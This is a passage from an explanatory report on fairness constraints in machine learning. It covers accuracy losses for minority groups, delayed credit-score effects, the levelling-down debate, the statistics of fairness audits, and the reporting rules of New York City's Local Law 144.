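Blum and Stangl also list demographic parity as inadequate, but their counterexample involves people missing from the data. If half of the minority's qualified applicants never enter the records, a perfect model that would approve half of each group approves only a third of the minority applicants on file. Wrong labels don't remove anyone, so in the hiring example the best model still selects 50% of each group, and demographic parity leads the employer to that model under the same condition as equal opportunity does.

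Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derived exact conditions for both criteria. They proved that Blum and Stangl's conditions for equal opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient, and that the conditions remain sufficient if the best model's error rate varies from person to person but stays below a fixed limit. Their proof uses the fact that this kind of bias changes each person's estimated probability of a positive label but not the order of people within a group, so shifting the threshold can undo the bias.

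They also extended the result to arbitrary data, either by letting the model abstain on a small fraction of cases or by requiring that the best available model already be fair and robust. In the second version, a fairness constraint can correct for biased labels when the best model on the true labels already satisfies the constraint, but a developer can't confirm that from the biased labels.

### What each kind of error costs

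Even if every label is right, a fall in accuracy may not leave the group worse off, because accuracy weights all errors equally. Among the first lender's 500 minority applicants, the constraint removed 25 wrongful rejections and added 125 wrongful approvals. The net increase of 100 errors lowered the group's accuracy by 20 points.

If the same numbers came from job interviews, 25 more qualified people would get a chance at the job, and 125 more unqualified people would spend an afternoon on an interview without being hired. In disease screening, 25 more patients would get a diagnosis and 125 more healthy people would have follow-up tests. The group benefits overall if a wrongful rejection harms its members more than five times as much as a wrongful approval, which is very plausible for an aggressive cancer but hard to believe for a loan.

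*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* describes a hospital whose screening model misses more lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The hospital could move the Black patients about whom the model is least certain from "low risk" to "high risk". Accuracy would fall, but the hospital would find more cancers, and most people would accept that trade. The possible harms depend on the disease. Breast cancer screening can lead to unnecessary surgery, while a missed case of rabies is so dangerous that doctors treat the patient even after a negative test. The harms also depend on how the prediction is used. In police face recognition, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. In a system that checks whether visa holders are reporting as required, a missed match can count against someone who did report.

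Whether the fall in accuracy is a good measure of harm therefore depends on the direction of the correction. If the minority starts with the higher selection rate, parity adds wrongful rejections instead of wrongful approvals. Wrongful rejections are harmful in lending, hiring and screening, so the fall in accuracy is a fair guide to the harm.

### Later effects of extra approvals

Someone who defaults on a loan has a worse credit record than someone who never got a loan. Liu, Dean and colleagues modelled this effect in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) and asked when a parity constraint lowers the average credit score of the group it is supposed to help.

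In their simulation, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points, a default lowers it by 150, and a rejection leaves it unchanged. A loan therefore raises the expected score only if the borrower's chance of repaying is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan lends only when that chance is above 80%. A modest increase in approvals helps the group because it reaches applicants between two thirds and 80%, whose scores would rise on average if they got loans. Approving applicants below two thirds lowers the group's expected average score.

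The first lender went far beyond it, since fewer than half of its minority borrowers repaid under the constraint. With these score changes, the average score of the 500 minority applicants would have risen by 9 points under the baseline model, but it fell by almost 25 under the constraint.

Group size matters again, because a small minority barely affects the selection rate that demographic parity sets for both groups. Liu and colleagues proved that if lending to the minority at the majority's unconstrained rate would lower the minority's average score, demographic parity will lower it when the minority is small enough. They proved a similar result for equal opportunity.

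In the 2003 credit score data that Hardt and colleagues had used, with Black borrowers as 18% of the population, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score, but equal opportunity did not, when the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. When the bank lost ten times as much, it lent so cautiously that neither constraint lowered the average.

The model covers a single round of lending, and the score changes are assumptions. It also assumes the scores are accurate. If a bank systematically underestimates the minority's scores, it approves too few minority applicants with or without demographic parity, and the constraint is less likely to raise approvals too much. The results can also change over many rounds. In simulations from *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), the disadvantaged group stagnated without a constraint.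 Equal opportunity improved both groups, and demographic parity eventually did too, after temporarily harming the advantaged group.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, repeated the exercise with a similar model in which rejection also lowers an applicant's score, by 50 points. They compared reducing the rejection rate of whichever group had the higher one with making the two groups' rates equal. When the aim was to reduce the higher rate, lowering the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 reduced the lender's own later losses, because borrowers who repaid became safer customers. When the aim was equal rates, the lender also raised the threshold for white applicants, who were 88% of the population, and in that case its later losses were lowest if it ignored fairness altogether.

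They also found a case in which accuracy rose because people were worse off. In an extreme test, repayment added nothing to a score and default lowered it by 150. As the lender approved more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell. Accuracy improved in the next round because the model correctly rejected people who would have repaid if the first loan had not damaged their finances. A developer who judged the policy by later accuracy would have considered it a success.

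### Avoidable losses and the value of equality

Whether a loss was avoidable depends on whether the developer treats demographic parity as a requirement. If parity is required and base rates differ between the groups, some error is unavoidable under Zhao and Gordon's bound, and the developer can only choose how to divide it between them. Without the requirement, the developer can avoid the loss entirely. The dispute is then about whether equality justifies the errors.

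*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* argues that strict equality usually isn't fair. The paper mainly criticizes levelling down, but its argument applies equally to a minority that gets nothing in return for its loss, as when the attribute-blind lender rejected all factory workers.

Strict egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself. Critics answer with the levelling-down objection. If a city abolished public housing, everyone would have equal access to it, and a strict egalitarian would have to call that an improvement in at least one respect, whatever happened to the tenants. Many people find this absurd because they think an outcome can't be better unless it is better for someone. A correct diagnosis is valuable to a patient regardless of how many other patients get one.

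Another objection is about respect. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. The closure left Black and white residents equally without public pools, but it still insulted Black residents by making clear that the city would rather have no pools than shared ones.

One reply is that most egalitarians value equality alongside welfare, so they can say that parity makes an outcome better in one respect and still judge it worse overall. This answers the charge of absurdity but concedes most of the practical point, because a developer who accepts it has to weigh the gain in equality against a 20-point loss of accuracy. Most fairness methods measure only the gap between groups.

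A more practical reply is that parity corrects past exclusion. American colleges have long spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's, and most could not afford to fund every team at that level. Lowering the men's budget is a reasonable way to end an unfair advantage. The same reasoning can justify accepting less accurate decisions about a minority, if approvals give its members access to jobs or credit that earlier generations were denied. It works best for scarce goods, where one group's loss makes room for another's gain. It works poorly for diagnoses because one group's loss doesn't make room for another's gain there.

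Levelling down can also be a temporary way to apply pressure. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to all couples until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could make a model worse for the majority so that a company can't release it until it works for the minority. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* accepts that such aims can justify levelling down in principle. But it objects that developers rarely state such an aim, and that a classifier has no information about how many loans or scans are available.

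Demographic parity can also guard against bad labels. It is the only one of the three criteria that doesn't use the recorded label, so an employer can check it without relying on the managers' judgements. This is a good argument in hiring, where there may be independent reasons to think the groups are equally qualified, but it is much weaker in medicine. If a disease really is twice as common in one group, equal diagnosis rates mean missed cases in that group, needless treatment in the other, or both. The safeguard also covers only how many people the model approves, because the model still uses the suspect labels to decide which ones.

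### What a developer needs to know

Whether the first lender harmed the minority group by approving 150 more of its applicants depends on how many of the 125 recorded as defaulters are mislabeled and on how the benefit of a correct approval compares with the harm of a wrong one. The table gives the break-even point, assuming the other 25 labels are correct.

| Wrong labels among the 125 | Good candidates among the 150 | Benefit of a correct approval needed to break even, relative to the cost of a wrong one |
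|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 times |
| 25 | 50 | 2 times |
| 50 | 75 | equal |
| 75 | 100 | half |

In the score changes used by Liu and colleagues, a default hurts a borrower twice as much as a repaid loan helps, so the group breaks even only if 75 of the 125 recorded defaults are mistakes. Payment records are very unlikely to be that wrong, so the lender's 20-point loss in accuracy almost certainly harms the group. For job interviews, a correct approval probably helps an applicant far more than five times as much as a wasted afternoon hurts. The group would then be better off despite the same 20-point loss, even if every label were right.

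## How an audit can detect the loss

An audit can measure a minority group's loss of accuracy by running the baseline model and the parity-constrained model on people with recorded labels and counting each model's errors in each group. If the minority group is small, few of these people belong to it, so its measured accuracy is imprecise and a real loss can be mistaken for chance variation.

### A worked audit

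Suppose a lender tests both models on the same 2,000 past applicants, 100 of whom belong to the minority. Measured accuracy falls from 80% to 70% for the minority and stays at 88% for the majority. Overall accuracy falls from 87.6% to 87.1%.

The margin of error is the distance around a measured accuracy that takes in the true value in about 95% of samples. It is roughly

1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of people)

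The margin of error for overall accuracy is 1.4 points, so a drop of 0.5 points is well within it. For the minority group's accuracy, the margin is 7.8 points with the baseline model and 9.0 points with the constrained one.

If the lender had tested each model on a separate sample of 100 minority applicants, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy would be √(7.8² + 9.0²), or 11.9 points. The ten-point drop is smaller than that, although it exceeds the margin for each model alone. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally accurate, would be about 0.10, so the drop would not have been statistically significant at the usual cut-off of 0.05.

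An audit can detect a smaller loss if it tests the models with and without the constraint on the same applicants rather than on separate samples. Some applicants are hard for any model to predict, and a sample that happens to contain many of them lowers both models' accuracy. Comparing the models applicant by applicant removes that source of noise.

| 100 minority applicants | Constrained model right | Constrained model wrong |
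|---|---|---|
| Baseline model right | 66 | 14 |
| Baseline model wrong | 4 | 16 |

The 82 applicants for whom both models are right or both are wrong carry no information about which model is better. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 (*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, 2018), uses only the other 18. If the constraint made no difference to the minority's accuracy, each of the 18 would be as likely to be newly wrong as newly right, like a coin toss. Of the 262,144 possible sequences of 18 tosses, 4,048 contain four heads or fewer. Doubling that count to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives an exact p-value of 0.03.

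The loss is probably real, but the audit measures its size imprecisely. The margin of error for the paired difference is about 8 points, so the true loss could be anywhere from 2 to 18 points.

The result depends on how many predictions change as well as on the net loss. If 25 predictions became wrong and 15 became right, the minority would still lose 10 points, but the p-value would be 0.15. If 10 became wrong and none became right, the p-value would be 0.002. With five or fewer changes, the p-value can't fall below 0.05, so in a group of 20 the test can't detect a loss smaller than 30 points.

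Pairing helps much less if the auditor pools the groups. Suppose the constraint also makes 40 correct predictions for majority applicants wrong and 40 wrong ones correct. Across all 2,000 applicants, 54 predictions then become wrong and 44 become correct, and the p-value is 0.36.

### How many people an audit needs

Now suppose the lender wants to detect a smaller loss, from 80% to 75%, using a separate sample for each model. To have an 80% chance of finding it at the 0.05 cut-off, the number of minority applicants in each sample has to be

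(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the cut-off and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the minority makes up 5% of applicants, each sample needs about 22,000 people.

A paired test needs fewer minority applicants. If predictions were newly wrong for 7% of them and newly right for 2%, half the rates in the worked audit, a test set of 5,600 with about 280 minority applicants would be enough. The worked audit found the loss partly by luck. With 100 minority applicants and true rates of 14% newly wrong and 4% newly right, the exact test would find the loss only about six times in ten.

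The choice of statistical test also affects whether an audit detects the loss. In simulations of 500 people, *FairTree* (2026) compared two ways of detecting that a model's errors differ between two groups. One had high power (a high chance of detecting a real difference) even when the smaller group was 20% of the sample, while the other, a permutation test, had low power at every group size. The smallest group simulated had 50 members, so the results don't cover a 5% minority, which would have had 25.

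Any audit that finds no loss should therefore state the smallest loss it could have detected. With 100 minority applicants and changes in the same proportions as in the worked audit, that is about 14 points. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, note that a clean result has at least three explanations: there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. They tested an audit procedure on synthetic patient data covering 16 diseases and 15 social characteristics, such as insurance and housing. For each characteristic, they counted the diseases with a statistically significant gap. This count correlated only moderately with the size of the gap (0.56), but the correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the audit could detect.

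### Models that disagree with themselves

Some models, such as the randomised classifiers of Agarwal and colleagues, give different answers on different runs. An auditor who only counts changed decisions will find many changes that have nothing to do with the constraint.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a medical agent built on a language model changes its action when nothing is altered between runs. They ran the agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases. It took a different action in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs. The rate ranged from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

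They also showed that the share of changed decisions is a poor measure of a real effect. If a change shifts the probability of an action, the expected share of changed decisions exceeds the average rerun rate by only the square of the shift. A shift of 10 percentage points adds one point, which is easy to miss against a background of 8.7%. The exact McNemar test avoids this problem because it uses the direction of the changes, and random changes are equally likely to go either way. It is valid with a single run per person if the people are independent. It can still miss effects that cancel out because some members of the group gain and others lose.

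### What each summary of accuracy reveals and misses

Auditors who want a single figure can choose from several. The table shows four for the first lender, whose constraint lowered minority accuracy from 88% to 68% without changing majority accuracy.

| Measure | Baseline model | Constrained model | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 87% | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.64% | 86.35% | 1.29 |
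| Group-averaged accuracy | 88% | 78% | 10 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 88% | 68% | 20 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, prevents a model from scoring well by ignoring a rare label. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Adult dataset, where 75.2% of people earn $50,000 or less. A model that predicts this for everyone has an accuracy of 75.2% and no disparity between groups, but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. However, balanced accuracy is hardly better than overall accuracy at detecting the minority's loss, because it gives equal weight to the labels, not to the groups. The lender's minority makes up 2.6% of the people who repay and 8.4% of those who default, so its errors have little effect on either rate.

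Group-averaged accuracy gives every group the same weight, so with two groups it reflects half of the minority's loss. With ten groups it would reflect a tenth, and a gain in one group can cancel a loss in another. Jung and colleagues average over every combination of group and label. By that measure the first lender loses 4.8 points, because the extra good borrowers it approves in the minority partly offset the extra defaulters. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that such an average can hide a fall in the majority's accuracy.

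Balanced accuracy can also miss a large fall in accuracy for one small subgroup. In one experiment, models predicted which of three age bands a person belonged to, using face photographs of people from four ethnic groups. One variant of a fairness-constrained training method had a balanced accuracy of 78.3%, compared with 78.8% for an unconstrained model. Its lowest subgroup accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 61.0% for the unconstrained model.

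Worst-group accuracy reveals a case like that only if the group that loses accuracy has the lowest accuracy afterwards. The second lender's constraint lowered minority accuracy from 96% to 85%, while majority accuracy stayed at 88%. Worst-group accuracy therefore fell from 88%, the majority's accuracy, to 85%, the minority's. This 3-point drop understates the minority's 11-point loss, and there would have been no drop if minority accuracy had fallen only to 88%.

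### Rare labels

Many audits report gaps in error rates instead of accuracy, and error rates are calculated from even fewer people. If 10% of the 100 minority applicants repaid, their true positive rate would be based on ten people and could change only in steps of 10 percentage points.

In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) listed every possible set of results for 56 people in two groups, more than 553 million in all, and calculated six fairness measures for each. The gaps in accuracy and selection rates behaved most consistently. Both took many different values however rare a label was, and were undefined only if a group was empty. The gap in true positive rates was exactly zero more often when few people had a positive label. With one positive case in each group, for example, each rate is either 0% or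 100%, so two of the four possible outcomes count as perfect parity. Gaps in precision were the least dependable, because precision is calculated only from the people the model approves.

Treating every possible result as equally likely is a strong assumption, and 56 people is very few, so Brzezinski and colleagues also trained six kinds of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from the Adult dataset. The measured gap in true positive rates became unstable when positive labels were rare, and the gap in false positive rates became unstable when negative labels were rare. Changing the groups' shares while keeping the labels balanced made little difference to the average gaps. A minority whose recorded labels are almost all the same is therefore harder to audit for equal opportunity or equalized odds than one would expect from its size alone.

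### Intersectional groups

An audit that reports accuracy by race and by sex separately can miss a loss for a group defined by both. Suppose a lender has 250 minority women, 250 minority men, 4,750 majority women and 4,750 majority men. A fairness constraint lowers accuracy by 20 points for minority women and raises it by 20 points for minority men. It also raises accuracy by about 1.05 points for majority women and lowers it by the same amount for majority men. These changes cancel out within each race, within each sex and overall, so the audit shows no change in accuracy even though the lender makes 50 more mistakes on the 250 minority women.

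Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, after a 2018 paper by Michael Kearns and colleagues. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the criterion that Kearns and colleagues proposed for selection rates. It multiplies each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's share of the population and requires the product to stay below a limit. For a subgroup that makes up 2.5% of the population, a gap of 20 points counts as half a point. This weighting partly allows for the noise in gaps measured on small subgroups. But overall accuracy weights a minority's loss in the same way, which is why the loss barely shows there.

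Ferrara and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a statistical test that adapts to a subgroup's size. The test compares the subgroup's selection rate with everyone else's. If both groups have at least 30 approvals and 30 rejections, it uses an ordinary margin of error. Otherwise, it starts from a neutral prior assumption about the rates, updates it with the observed counts, draws many plausible sets of rates, and checks whether zero lies within the middle 95% of the resulting gaps.

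They also calculated when a subgroup is too small for the test to detect a disadvantage. If a model rejects 30% of people overall, a subgroup of ten needs at least six rejections before the test finds a disadvantage. If the model rejects half of everyone, the same subgroup needs at least nine. If the model rejects 90%, a subgroup with fewer than 35 members can't show a significant disadvantage even if the model rejects all of them.

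### The lowest of many measurements

Dividing people into smaller groups creates the opposite risk, of finding differences that don't exist. Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate for each of 20 subgroups, and the test set contains 50 people from each. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 5.7 points. On average, the lowest of the 20 will be about 69%, and the highest will be about 21 points above it. Worst-group accuracy therefore looks worse as an auditor includes more small groups.

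Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common summaries of differences between groups, including the gap between highest and lowest, and found that all of them overstate the true differences. For the variance between groups, the average excess has a simple form:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In the example, the true variance is zero, but the measured variance averages 32 squared points, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. Subtracting an estimate of this excess removes the bias.

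Bootstrapping, a common way to get margins of error, can overstate the differences between groups if the auditor doesn't correct for chance variation. It draws new samples from the test set, which adds a second round of chance variation to the one already in that set. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 repetitions, the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance, while intervals corrected for both rounds contained it more than 99% of the time. On the Adult dataset, the ordinary method indicated clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age. With the correction, the data were also consistent with no difference.

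The correction applies to the spread across all groups, so it doesn't identify which group has lost accuracy. An auditor who tests each group separately has to allow for the number of tests. With 20 independent tests at the 0.05 cut-off and no real losses, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 64%. Dividing the cut-off by 20 prevents this, but the worked audit's p-value of 0.03 would then be far above the new cut-off. That p-value counts as evidence only because the lender had decided beforehand to examine that one minority.

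### Tomar's audit of census data

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) reports the largest direct test of how much such noise matters. Tomar used American census surveys from four years to predict income, employment, public health insurance and whether people had moved. Each audit compared an unconstrained baseline with four fairness methods, grouping people by race, by sex and by both together. The study covered 560 combinations of task, data split and random seed. Tomar left out subgroups with fewer than 25 people in the test data, which left an average of 12 of the 18 combinations of race and sex.

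One of the methods set separate thresholds for each group to satisfy equalized odds. It lowered accuracy by an average of 13.3 points both overall and in the worst race-and-sex subgroup. Part of this drop comes from the method's different goal rather than the constraint, because its thresholds maximise balanced accuracy while the baseline uses its default threshold. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 in the worst subgroup.

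Tomar then looked for losses that an audit by race or sex alone would miss. A case counted if a method narrowed the gap for race or for sex by at least one point but either widened the gap between race-and-sex subgroups by at least one point or lowered the worst subgroup's accuracy by at least half a point. The equalized-odds thresholds caused such a loss in 94.2% of the cases in which they narrowed a gap.

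That rate is less damning when compared with how often the same thing happens without a fairness method. Tomar compared pairs of baseline models that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the data sample. When one model in a pair had a narrower gap for race or sex, it was worse at the intersection, by the same definition, 55.0% of the time. The other three methods together had a rate of 46.9%, below this baseline.

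The 94.2% rate is still far above the rerun rate of 55.0%, but most of those cases involve models that nobody would choose. Tomar's audit recommends a model only if its accuracy is within one percentage point of the baseline's, and only 1.7% of the cases met that condition. Among those cases, the rate was 61.7%, with a 95% interval of 53.5% to 70.1%, which includes the rerun rate.

It is harder to tell whether one subgroup lost more than the rest. Tomar compared every subgroup's results under the baseline and constrained models and found that the subgroup with the largest loss typically lost 7.6 points more than the population. But picking the largest loss among a dozen small subgroups exaggerates the excess, which was already 5.6 points between pairs of baseline models. In balanced accuracy, the excess was 5.6 points with the constraint and 6.2 points between baseline models. Tomar concludes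 that the thresholds caused levelling down, lowering accuracy about equally in every subgroup.

This conclusion rests mainly on balanced accuracy, since in plain accuracy an excess of 2 points over the reruns remains. The averages also combine tasks with different results. For income, the worst subgroup's accuracy fell by 13.2 points and overall accuracy by 9.5, while in the other three tasks the worst subgroup's accuracy fell slightly less than overall accuracy. When the worst subgroup's accuracy fell, the constrained model had a different worst subgroup from the baseline in 73.4% of cases, compared with 58.4% for reruns, a difference clearly larger than the noise.

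The study did not impose demographic parity, so it is weak evidence about that constraint. Equalized odds tends to lower accuracy for the groups a model predicts best, so a broad loss would be expected in theory. But the study's lesson for auditors applies to any constraint. They should calculate every rate a second time from reruns of the baseline model and publish both results.

### Missing and inferred group labels

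Many organisations don't record race, or record it for only some people. Tomar hid varying shares of the group labels from the fairness methods and checked whether the audit still recommended the same method. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of cases, but it changed in 53.8% when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different seed. With no labels at all, the rate rose to 60.2%. Most of this increase was an artefact, because two of the methods produce exactly the baseline model when they have no labels. Counting identical models as one lowered the rate to 43.7%.

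These results concern the choice of a method. Tomar kept the full labels for measuring accuracy, so the results don't show that an auditor can measure a group's loss of accuracy without knowing who belongs to the group.

Missing group labels weaken an audit considerably, even when they are missing at random. If the lender in the worked audit knew the group of only half its minority applicants, it would expect to find about 7 newly wrong predictions and 2 newly right ones. The minority's measured loss would still be 10 points, but the p-value would be 0.18. If people who distrust the lender are less likely to state their race, and the model is also less accurate for them, the measured loss may be wrong.

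Some auditors infer the missing labels from names, addresses or other data. Mistakes in this step distort the results most for small groups. Suppose a method correctly labels 80% of minority members and 95% of majority members. Among the first lender's 10,000 applicants, it would assign 875 to the minority, of whom only 400 belong there. If its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the audit would show the minority's 20-point loss as 9.1 points, even though the inferred label is right for 94% of applicants.

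Inferring group membership is especially risky when auditing an attribute-blind model, because the auditor's mistakes are likely to be related to the model's. In the earlier example, 50 minority factory workers lost loans under the constraint because they resembled the majority. An auditor who inferred group membership from jobs would count those 50 as majority members and could find no minority loss.

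### Pooling information across small groups

Auditors often drop groups that are too small to measure or merge them into "other", as *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) observes. The paper instead fits one regression to all the subgroups, so the estimate for minority women, for instance, also draws on results for minority men and majority women. It reports that this gives considerably more accurate estimates than measuring each subgroup separately, even for subgroups with fewer than 25 people.

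*SureMap* (2024) sets out the two extremes between which such methods lie. Measuring each group separately is unbiased but very noisy for small groups. Using the overall average for every group is stable but generally biased. A simple compromise is a weighted average:

pooled estimate = w × group's own result + (1 − w) × overall result

w = variance of true results across groups / (that variance + squared standard error of the group's result)

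The worked audit found an accuracy loss of 10 points in the minority, with a standard error of 4.1 points, and a loss of 0.5 points overall. If true losses typically vary by 3 points from group to group, w is 0.35 and the pooled estimate of the minority's loss is 3.8 points. If they vary by 10 points, the pooled estimate is 8.6 points. An auditor with many groups can estimate this variation from the data, but with two groups the estimate of the variation is close to a guess.

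Pooling reduces the average estimation error across many groups by moving unusual results towards the rest. When a constraint harms only one small group, pooling therefore shrinks the estimate of that group's loss. A regression that adds up separate effects of race and sex would likewise underestimate a loss confined to minority women. A pooled estimate is useful next to the group's own result but shouldn't replace it.

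*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) treats noise more cautiously, counting only the part of a subgroup's gap that chance can't explain. This score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. For the loss in the worked audit, where the interval runs from 2 to 18 points, it would be about 2. The method guards well against false alarms, but the score is zero whenever the interval contains zero, as it nearly always does for a very small group. An average over many small subgroups can therefore look excellent because the audit had too few people to detect a gap.

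### The figures an audit should publish

An auditor can expose the loss by publishing four counts for each group and recorded label: how many people both models classified correctly, how many neither did, how many went from correct to incorrect, and how many went from incorrect to correct. The table gives these counts for the worked audit, using invented but consistent numbers for each label.

| Group and recorded label | People | Right under both models | Newly wrong | Newly right | Wrong under both models |
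|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, repaid | 30 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Minority, defaulted | 70 | 46 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Majority, repaid | 1,140 | 1,006 | 20 | 20 | 94 |
| Majority, defaulted | 760 | 626 | 20 | 20 | 94 |

Anyone can calculate the rest from these rows. Minority accuracy falls from 80 to 70 in 100. The exact test requires only the 14 newly wrong and 4 newly right predictions. The minority's selection rate rises from 30% to 46%, while the majority's stays at 60%. All 14 of the minority's new errors are approvals of people who defaulted, which a reader needs to know to judge whether the loss is a harm.

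To guard against misreading, the auditor can include the same table for two runs of the baseline model, which shows how much changes by chance, and report the number of people whose group is unknown or inferred. Where the data allow, the auditor should also give a row for each intersection of groups. If a subgroup is too small to test, the auditor should still report its counts and the smallest loss the audit could have detected in it.

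## What audit rules require to be reported

Few audit rules require reporting errors by group, and those that do usually cover only the model in use, not the baseline model.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor works out each category's selection rate and its impact ratio:

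impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

The auditor calculates the rates and ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together. The employer publishes them, along with the number of applicants in each category and the number whose category is unknown. The rule sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool selected the right people.

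Suppose an employer's tool has the selection rates of the earlier example with uncertain labels, where the minority makes up 10% of 10,000 applicants.

| | Baseline model | Parity-constrained model | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority selection rate | 20% | 47% | Yes |
| Majority selection rate | 50% | 47% | Yes |
| Minority impact ratio | 0.40 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Minority accuracy | 79.5% | 72.2% | No |
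| Overall accuracy | 75.5% | 74.6% | No |

The audit shows a large improvement but not the 7.3-point loss. An employer could publish the same figures by picking 47% of each group at random.

A reader who had kept the previous year's audit could work out that at least 27% of the minority's decisions had changed, but not how many of the new decisions were wrong. That comparison is often impossible. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected these audits for *Auditing the Audits* and noticed employers and auditors posting new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which overwrote the old ones.

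For tools that score candidates, the ratio is instead based on the fraction of each category that scores above the median of all applicants. In the example, the median is 0.47, and 23% of the minority and 53% of the majority score above it, so the ratio is 0.43. If the employer reaches parity by setting a separate threshold for each group, the scores don't change, so the ratio stays at 0.43 and the audit shows neither the new parity nor the resulting loss of accuracy. Gerchick and colleagues object to the median because employers choose their own cut-offs. An employer that advanced only candidates scoring above 0.7 would select 30% of the majority and nobody from the minority, and the published ratio would still be 0.43.

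### Categories below 2%

The final rule lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the auditor's reason for the exclusion, the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, point out that the exclusion is consistent with the federal guidelines on employee selection.

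The city's own sample audit shows what a report can leave out. It divides 2,571 applicants into 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. Only Native American or Alaska Native women have an impact ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. They number 17, or 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could have omitted their ratio. That ratio is weak evidence, though, because the tool selected 7 of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90.

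The exclusion also applies to intersections. A racial group that makes up 3% of applicants appears in the table for race, but if half of its members are women, the auditor can leave both its women and its men out of the combined ratios.

### Compliance with the New York law

Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits in 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison by race or by race and sex together. In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the official definition. Auditors had mostly disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison group. The 2% provision often removed the ratios for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander applicants and for American Indian and Alaska Native applicants.

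Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range that a group's selection rate could take if all x unknown applicants belonged to it:

selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

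On that assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%. The first assumption is extreme, as they acknowledge, but it shows how unreliable a small group's ratio can be. The city's sample audit has 250 unknown applicants. If all of them were Native American or Alaska Native women, that group's ratio could be anything from 0.05 to 1.84.

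The rule permits test data when an employer has too few past decisions, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Some of these audits included no real candidates, and in at least one, the scores came from a random number generator. Random scores give every group about the same rate, so the impact ratios are good regardless of how the tool behaves.

It is also unclear how many employers failed to publish a required audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study of the law, explains that employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools are covered.

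The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

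Enforcement may be getting stricter. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and by November 2026 it had more staff, a new research and analytics division and a declared interest in algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The city council has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026). But an employer can still comply fully with Local Law 144 without publishing anything about accuracy.

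### The EU AI Act

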